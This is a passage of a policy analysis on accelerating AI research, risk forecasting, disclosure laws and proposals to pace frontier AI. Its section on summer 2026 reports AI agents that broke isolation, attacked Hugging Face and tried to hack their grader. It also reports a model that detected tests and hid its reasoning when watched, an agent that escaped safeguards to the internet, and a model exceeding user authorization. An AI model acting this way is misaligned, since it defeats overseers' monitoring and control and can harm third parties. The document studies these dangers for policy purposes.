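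Some of this disagreement comes from differences in access to Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the released models can explain the scores by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this explanation. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, so Naam could not have included them all even if the company had shown him everything.

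METR's estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from every developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that computers can't check automatically.

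Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. Infobae reports that in informal polls they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's experiment in early 2025 had shown that such impressions can be wrong. Experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) later estimated that programmers from the same group took 18% less time with newer tools, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. That estimate may understate the speedup, because some of the people and tasks that gain most from AI had dropped out of the experiment.

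The employees and METR could both be right. If AI made half of a company's research 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

On balance, the evidence supports METR's view on whether Anthropic's measured progress has sped up. It has much less bearing on Naam's larger claim that the acceleration will not run away.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

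In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) grants that AI might approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself at an ever faster rate until it far surpassed people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months and then becomes infinite. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth so often levels off. In 1960, three scientists fitted a similar curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population on that date was a little over eight billion.

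Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry doubled the capacity of its chips about every two years, but its research productivity fell eighteenfold, so it kept up that pace only by using vastly more money and labour. Thorstad expects machines to face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher. Bottlenecks would also slow them. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times as fast.

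Smith sums up the dispute as whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. As a toy calculation, suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes a year, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as productive but the next doubling 1.25 times as hard. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, then take about five years. If the two numbers are swapped, they take 26 years. Nobody has measured either number well, so informed people can agree about the past year and still expect very different progress over the coming decades.

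Thorstad's standard of proof is reasonable for deciding what to believe but too high for deciding whether to prepare, because three or four doublings could be enough to make AI dangerous. Smith notes that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had stumped mathematicians, and nobody calls that an explosion. A government therefore needs rules for very capable AI even if Thorstad is right.

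### Can such numbers guide policy?

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a probability should rest on past frequencies, as when an insurer counts car crashes, or on a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer calculates the path of an asteroid. According to the paper, neither method works for extinction by AI, so the estimates are only personal judgements with numbers attached, and a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on that basis.

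Experience cannot easily correct these judgements either. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3%, but it would shift the odds between the two by less than 3%.

Sarma and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They treat a wide spread of forecasts as a reason to plan for early dates as well as late ones. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They ask whether it is plausible and serious, and whether they are ready. Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which observations should make planners think again. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. Agents have already done this for some very well-specified projects, so planners who had adopted that trigger would now have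 to decide whether those projects count.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put more trust in numerical estimates. They want developers to trace each path from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of each step, and regulators to compare the result with a limit that society has chosen. They note that current tests mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input into the calculation. The risk from a model's knowledge of pathogens, for instance, also depends on how many people would try to misuse it and how many would succeed.

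This method works well for nuclear power, where engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. For AI, it would probably help most with cyberattacks and other misuse, since investigators can observe attackers. For loss of control to a superintelligence, it would mostly break one guess into several smaller ones. That can still help people see which guess they disagree about.

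How much the spread of estimates matters depends on what a rule costs. If we value a life at $10 million, as Jones does, a rule that removed a tenth of the risk of extinction would be worth $30,000 a person on the AI experts' estimate and $3,800 on the superforecasters'. (Both figures should be lower, since the deaths might be decades away.) A testing programme that cost $50 a person would be well worth it on either estimate, but a restriction that cost $10,000 a person would be worth it only on the experts'. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these forecasts can't justify the most expensive measures. The case for a cheap rule doesn't depend on which forecast we choose, though it is harder to tell whether the rule would remove any risk at all.

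### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to a danger that arrives too quickly for the government to respond.

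Researchers disagree about which mistake is more likely. "A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, called for governments to base rules on a better scientific understanding of the risks, particularly a model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what people could already do with a search engine or a textbook. Without this understanding, a government might restrict a model for revealing information already available in libraries.

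Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) that a demand for evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco companies spent decades asking for more research into whether smoking caused cancer, and paid for much of it. AI companies are in an even stronger position, because they hold most of the evidence about their own systems and decide what outsiders may study. Casper and his co-authors therefore think regulation should first produce evidence. They list 15 ways to do this, such as registering the most capable models and requiring independent audits.

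The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Bommasani and his co-authors also want companies to disclose more. They differ mainly over what a government should do in the meantime. The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about companies' motives, but it understates the difficulty of getting evidence. Researchers could count the smokers who died, but a superintelligence might cause no deaths until it was too late. Anyone who asks for evidence of that danger has to accept indirect evidence, such as experiments on weaker models and near misses.

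### Disclosure first

California's policy comes close to a compromise. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for expensive models, and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), recommended "trust but verify". Developers would publish how they test and secure their models, outsiders would check those claims, and the law would protect employees who reported problems. Officials would also collect reports of harmful incidents after release to learn about dangers the tests had missed.

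The advisers counted simulations, deliberate attacks on models and the history of other industries as evidence, because the science of testing AI is so immature. They didn't require proof of harm first. This partly answers Casper's objection, even though Bommasani was one of the two lead writers.

California turned much of this advice into law with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

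METR's work at Anthropic shows the limits of publishing. Anthropic says the evidence it redacted could help other developers go faster. If so, full disclosure would add to the danger, but the public can't check the claim. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader might well reach a different conclusion. A law could avoid the worst of this problem by requiring companies to show such evidence to a regulator in confidence. The public would still have to trust the regulator, but the regulator would not need the company's permission to speak.

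### Promises that depend on evidence

If-then commitments are another way to make rules when forecasts are unreliable. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help a novice make a biological weapon may still agree on what a developer should do if it can. In "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction" (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained that these commitments let a company avoid costly precautions against dangers that haven't appeared, while requiring it to act if they do.

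Anthropic published the first major example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the policy, Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding stronger protection against theft and against questions about weapons. It had not established that the model needed this protection, but couldn't rule it out.

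In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, rewriting the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would then set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could just as well have made it in 2023, and it gave up the promise as its models approached the abilities that might have made it hard to keep. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) still credits frontier developers with firm commitments to halt if safeguards are missing. That no longer describes Anthropic, although its new policy does provide for public reports on risk.

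Another of the company's commitments was tested within months. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* (Rodriguez) reports that Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August, it said in a public document that it had not reached this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but judged that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed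 it already.

The promise has a threshold of 2, and the best measurement is 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could honestly say either yes or no, so the wording of the rule matters a great deal. The company can wait if the safeguards are due once it is confident that the factor exceeds 2, but they are due now if the rule requires them as soon as it can't rule this out. The second version follows the reasoning Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4, and it suits an early warning much better because a false alarm leads only to some extra security.

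The trigger also has to allow for delay. METR published its verdict on the July models 16 weeks later, in November, and by then Anthropic had trained newer ones. If safeguards take six months to install and a review takes four, the trigger should come at least ten months before the danger.

Someone other than the developer should also decide whether the trigger has fired. In its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very low risk. But METR works inside the company by invitation and can't order it to do anything. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, promised a further report on where Anthropic stands under its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That report would be welcome,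 but the company would again be judging itself.

Mengesha wants a public registry where developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file if-then plans for given emergencies. An authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if their plan's trigger was met and they failed to act. A bond would have made it more expensive for Anthropic to drop its promise in February. It would not settle whether 1.9 meets a threshold of 2, so the authority would need power to interpret the plans as well as collect them.

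Mengesha also cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When the players are unsure how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it and understand the stakes. These results weaken the hope that shared humility will lead companies to restrain themselves, because not knowing where the danger begins may make each company less willing to stop.

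### Rules for several futures at once

Analysts can look for a policy that does tolerably in all the futures they consider, instead of asking which future is most likely. Mengesha recommends a version called robust decision making, in which analysts test each plan against hundreds of possible futures to find out when it fails. In this invented example with three futures, scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the largest gap in any future between a policy's score and the best score for that future.

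| Policy | Slow progress, mild harms | Fast progress, manageable harms | Fast progress, severe danger | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 100 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Disclosure only | 98 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| Compulsory tests, with power to block a model | 80 | 85 | 50 | 20 |
| Immediate halt | 40 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

Compulsory testing is best in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 20 points behind the best option, and people can choose it without estimating how likely each future is. They still have to agree on which futures to consider. If they leave out the severe danger because they find it far-fetched, disclosure becomes the safest choice, with a largest shortfall of 15. They also have to assume that the tests work. If a dangerous system can pass them, testing might score only 10 in the third future, and its largest shortfall would rise to 60, no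 better than disclosure or a halt.

### From disclosure to compulsory testing

Amodei changed his mind in a similar way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or slip out of control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Experience with its own policy had also made it wary of fixed lists of requirements. He writes that requirements that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A legislature would find it much harder than a company to rewrite such a list.

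Amodei decided that disclosure alone was no longer enough after Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He now wants a system like the one for aircraft, in which independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism. He would hold off on stricter controls, like those on nuclear materials, until there is evidence that AI needs them. He also wants regulators to approve AI-discovered medicines faster, since the usual seven or eight years reflect an expectation that most new drugs will disappoint.

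The comparison with aircraft works well for cyberattacks, which testers can stage in a laboratory, but less well for loss of control. Inspectors know a great deal about why aeroplanes crash, whereas there is no agreed test for whether an AI system would act against its overseers, and a capable system might recognize that it was being tested.

Blocking a release would also not address the danger from models used inside the company. The newest models that METR studied at Anthropic were unreleased, and the company was already using its most capable internal model for research. A developer could obey a ban on release and still use a dangerous model to help build its successor. A law based on Amodei's plan should therefore require the tests before a company uses a model for internal work.

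Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that the CEO's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using rules to protect its own dominance. Rich companies could more easily afford compulsory tests, but the threshold would exempt most small developers. The proposal could also be good policy even if it serves Anthropic's interests.

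The American government has preferred voluntary agreements. At the White House on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

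A voluntary accord has advantages when nobody knows which rules will work. The companies could sign it without waiting years for Congress and revise it as they learn, but they could also revise it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The accord's effectiveness will depend largely on what the auditors may see and whom they may tell. Congress could make just those terms compulsory and require the auditors to report serious problems to a regulator even if the company objects. Officials would then hear of a danger before the public could see it, and the requirement would do little harm if the fears about AI are exaggerated.

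## What would slowing the frontier involve, and what has happened when it was tried?

An auditor's warning achieves little unless a developer slows down in response. Developers delayed parts of their own work several times in 2026, mostly by a few weeks. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed common rules that would hold every developer back at certain points. The first prominent request for a pause came more than three years earlier, and no major developer agreed to it.

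### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed it, while Amodei and Altman did not. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers opposed the letter because they thought it neglected the present misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

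No major developer announced a pause in response. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Even so, nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months, but there was no plan for using that time.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Researchers therefore couldn't have learned much from them about controlling such behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are a "gold mine" of insight into what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

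This is the argument about learning again, and it is a good one for experiments. But governments could have used six months in 2023 to start work on testing agencies, chip tracking and incident reporting, which take years to set up and don't depend on how capable the latest model is.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Agents it had meant to isolate contacted one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

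Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess by the head of a rival company, though he admits Anthropic has had similar, less severe incidents.

In the same month, employees of the leading American developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan report more than 1,300 signatures in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

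Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims in the argument for being able to slow down: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that the ability to slow down is a good response. They remain uncertain but recommend preparing now with policies that would do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. This is easier to defend than an immediate slowdown, but it postpones the hard decision about when a government should use the tools it has built.

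### OpenAI stops and restarts

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for about two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold for a few weeks. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

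OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), safety testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few weeks were evidently enough to repair known security faults, but not to give the testers a reliable way to examine the model.

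On 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It hasn't said for how long, but it had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the pause can't have lasted much more than two months. OpenAI said in a statement on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

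Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorized. OpenAI presumably gave up the revenue the model would have earned before its successor arrived.

All these decisions followed an incident or a bad test result, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. They show that a leading company can pause for a few weeks and survive commercially, but none of the pauses lasted long enough to show what a year's delay would cost.

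### Anthropic waits before training

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company wants to get better at detecting misuse first.

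Much of the company's work continued. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), small-scale research went on, dozens of technical staff moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Amodei expects the continuing research to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Meanwhile, staff found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems.

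Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares rose by about 10% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence about the cost.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, though only Anthropic can confirm its exact length. The delay did not affect what Anthropic sold that autumn, because the company released two new models on 9 November.

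The delay may have done little to slow dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it postponed them by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is plausible if most progress comes from research that continues while the large run is on hold. On that view, the delay mainly gave Anthropic better security and some time for alignment work.

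### Amodei's five principles

In September Amodei had proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had committed only to being monitored, and that any slowing depended on others. The delay and the other November measures partly answer this objection.

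Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great and he believes that people can build it safely. He now wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require one before a release, and also whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; make companies disclose serious incidents |
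| Testing and audits | Have a government agency or licensed outsiders test models; let officials block training, internal use or release if the danger to the public is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent experts roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Make a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve its successors; let an agency extend the wait |
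| Pacing | Let officials block the training or use of a model that reaches a given capability without safeguards to match |

Unlike Amodei's June proposal, these principles would let officials block a model's internal use. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the rules.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts it would have much effect. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also finds that evaluators at the leading companies have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. His doubts apply least to the waiting period,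 since an evaluator with access to a company's records could check the dates.

### What a waiting period does

The wait is meant to stop AI research from speeding up faster than people can follow. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. As an invented example, suppose that each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and that each one doubles the speed of research once it starts to help. Without a wait, the first four models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 days in all.

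Now suppose that a new model must wait before it helps with research, which continues at the previous speed in the meantime. The four models take 246 days with a 14-day wait and 315 days with a 75-day wait. The longer wait also gives people 38 days instead of 15 to study the third model before the fourth arrives, which is the shortest gap between models.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, he makes the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

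Under Amodei's wording, the slowdown would apply only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The exemption for safety work creates a similar problem, because a tool that finds errors in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable. Anthropic currently decides whether building such a tool counts as safety work.

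Competition explains the gap between 14 days and 60, which can look like hypocrisy. A company with a lead of a few months would lose much of it by waiting 60 to 90 days after each major model while its rivals did not. It would lose far less if everyone had to wait. That is a good argument for a law, and it also means that the 14-day trial will provide little evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a wait long enough to hurt its competitive position.

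### OpenAI's limit and how to measure it

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's statement. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would also have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

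Amodei's waiting period limits how fast AI improves, whereas OpenAI's thresholds would limit how capable it becomes. Under a waiting period alone, developers could eventually reach any level of capability, however poor their safeguards, while thresholds alone would let them move very quickly up to the next threshold. Amodei's fifth principle is close to OpenAI's thresholds, but he wants a law, while Altman and Brockman write about shared standards.

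OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss is −ln p. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over N tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N].

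Suppose two models read the same two tokens:

- Model A gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its average loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39, so its perplexity is 4.
- Model B gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2. Its average loss is 0.69, so its perplexity is 2.

On average, model A was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and model B as if it were choosing between two. A lower score is better.

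In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the scores of the company's models on a set of its own computer code. Each score is the model's average loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, models became strikingly good at cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

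He would like developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone passes it, such as finding a new way to monitor AI once reading its written reasoning stops working. This is a reasonable use of humility, because developers need only expect that new abilities will appear beyond the limit, without forecasting which will be dangerous.

Pachocki admits four faults in the measure:

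- Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, including reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small gain could mean a large leap in ability.

The most serious problem is that perplexity does not reflect later training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although it came almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress between the two models. Differences in data might be easier to handle if an independent body tested every model on the same secret text, although models also divide text into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to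 Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubts that the companies' scores are directly comparable.

Perplexity also can't measure the gap between AI and human abilities, which OpenAI says it wants to limit. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, so on this measure machines overtook people years ago. OpenAI would need another test to decide when a system had moved too far ahead of its overseers.

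Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Until someone settles these points, OpenAI can support limits without having to follow any.

### A longer slowdown

The AI Futures Project thinks both companies ask for too little. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than six to twelve months. A slowdown in the US alone would soon use up that lead, so Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

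In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends "Plan A" rather than forecasting what will happen. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to regulate frontier AI jointly and check on each other, and they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely" during that time. Unlike the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the plan lets companies keep moving towards superintelligence.

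Life under Plan A would still change very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Many people would not recognize this as a slowdown, and governments would have a great deal to manage even if nothing went wrong with the AI systems.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. This plan is more definite than Amodei's, and it covers what to do if negotiations fail. But the opening pause would use up part of a short lead, and the government would need to judge correctly whether China was negotiating sincerely or stalling.

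Whether ten years is too long depends on the size of the risk and the pace of safety research, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch. Lifland and Amodei both want time for safety work and differ mainly over how much of that work remains. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence.

Representative Greg Casar wants to go further than either of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

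### Is pacing futile?

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not welcome the September proposal. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". He concludes that the slowdown won't happen. China's reaction is easy to understand, since Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping advanced chips from China, which would preserve the American lead.

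The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes this criticism using a model of a two-player race. In one outcome, the leader slows down while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut off. This suggests that sharing evidence of accidents with China could matter more than export controls. As a modest start, the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

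According to the same article, probably nobody could verify a speed limit. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, which limited Soviet and American missiles, but satellites could count missiles. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did not cover underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

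This objection is strong against a speed limit between hostile states but weaker within one country, where a law can put evaluators inside AI labs. To enforce a waiting period, they would have to check which model had worked on which project, and when, but they would not have to measure the rate of self-improvement. An agreement with China would need inspectors with much the same access, which neither government has offered.

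Even within the United States, a voluntary slowdown depends on what rivals do. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to wait. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. These cases are good reasons not to leave pacing to the companies, though they don't make it futile.

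### Who would gain from the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's idea very dangerous. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that the largest companies can afford large legal teams, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public, has an interest in the outcome.

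The objection is much stronger against some of the five principles than others. Audits and risk reports could protect the leaders unless the law exempted small developers. A waiting period would instead mainly restrict the company with the best model, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning machines but never discusses aligning the people who could switch them off. Amodei does ask for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But a government that can block a company's internal research could still use that power to punish a critic or help a friend, and courts might take months to correct the abuse.

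Lifland accepts that such decisions would often rest on disputed judgement, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. He would still rather give the power to the government than trust companies to weigh public dangers against their own profits. For now, he prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A legislature worried about abuse could start with a cap or a fixed waiting period, since either leaves officials less room for favouritism than a power to decide whether each model is safe enough.

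Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, expects the debate to resume when the new Congress meets in January, the same month Anthropic must decide whether its next model is ready to train.

### Slowing down to go faster

Some supporters of rapid progress also favour pacing. Rao (2026) adapts a military saying in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

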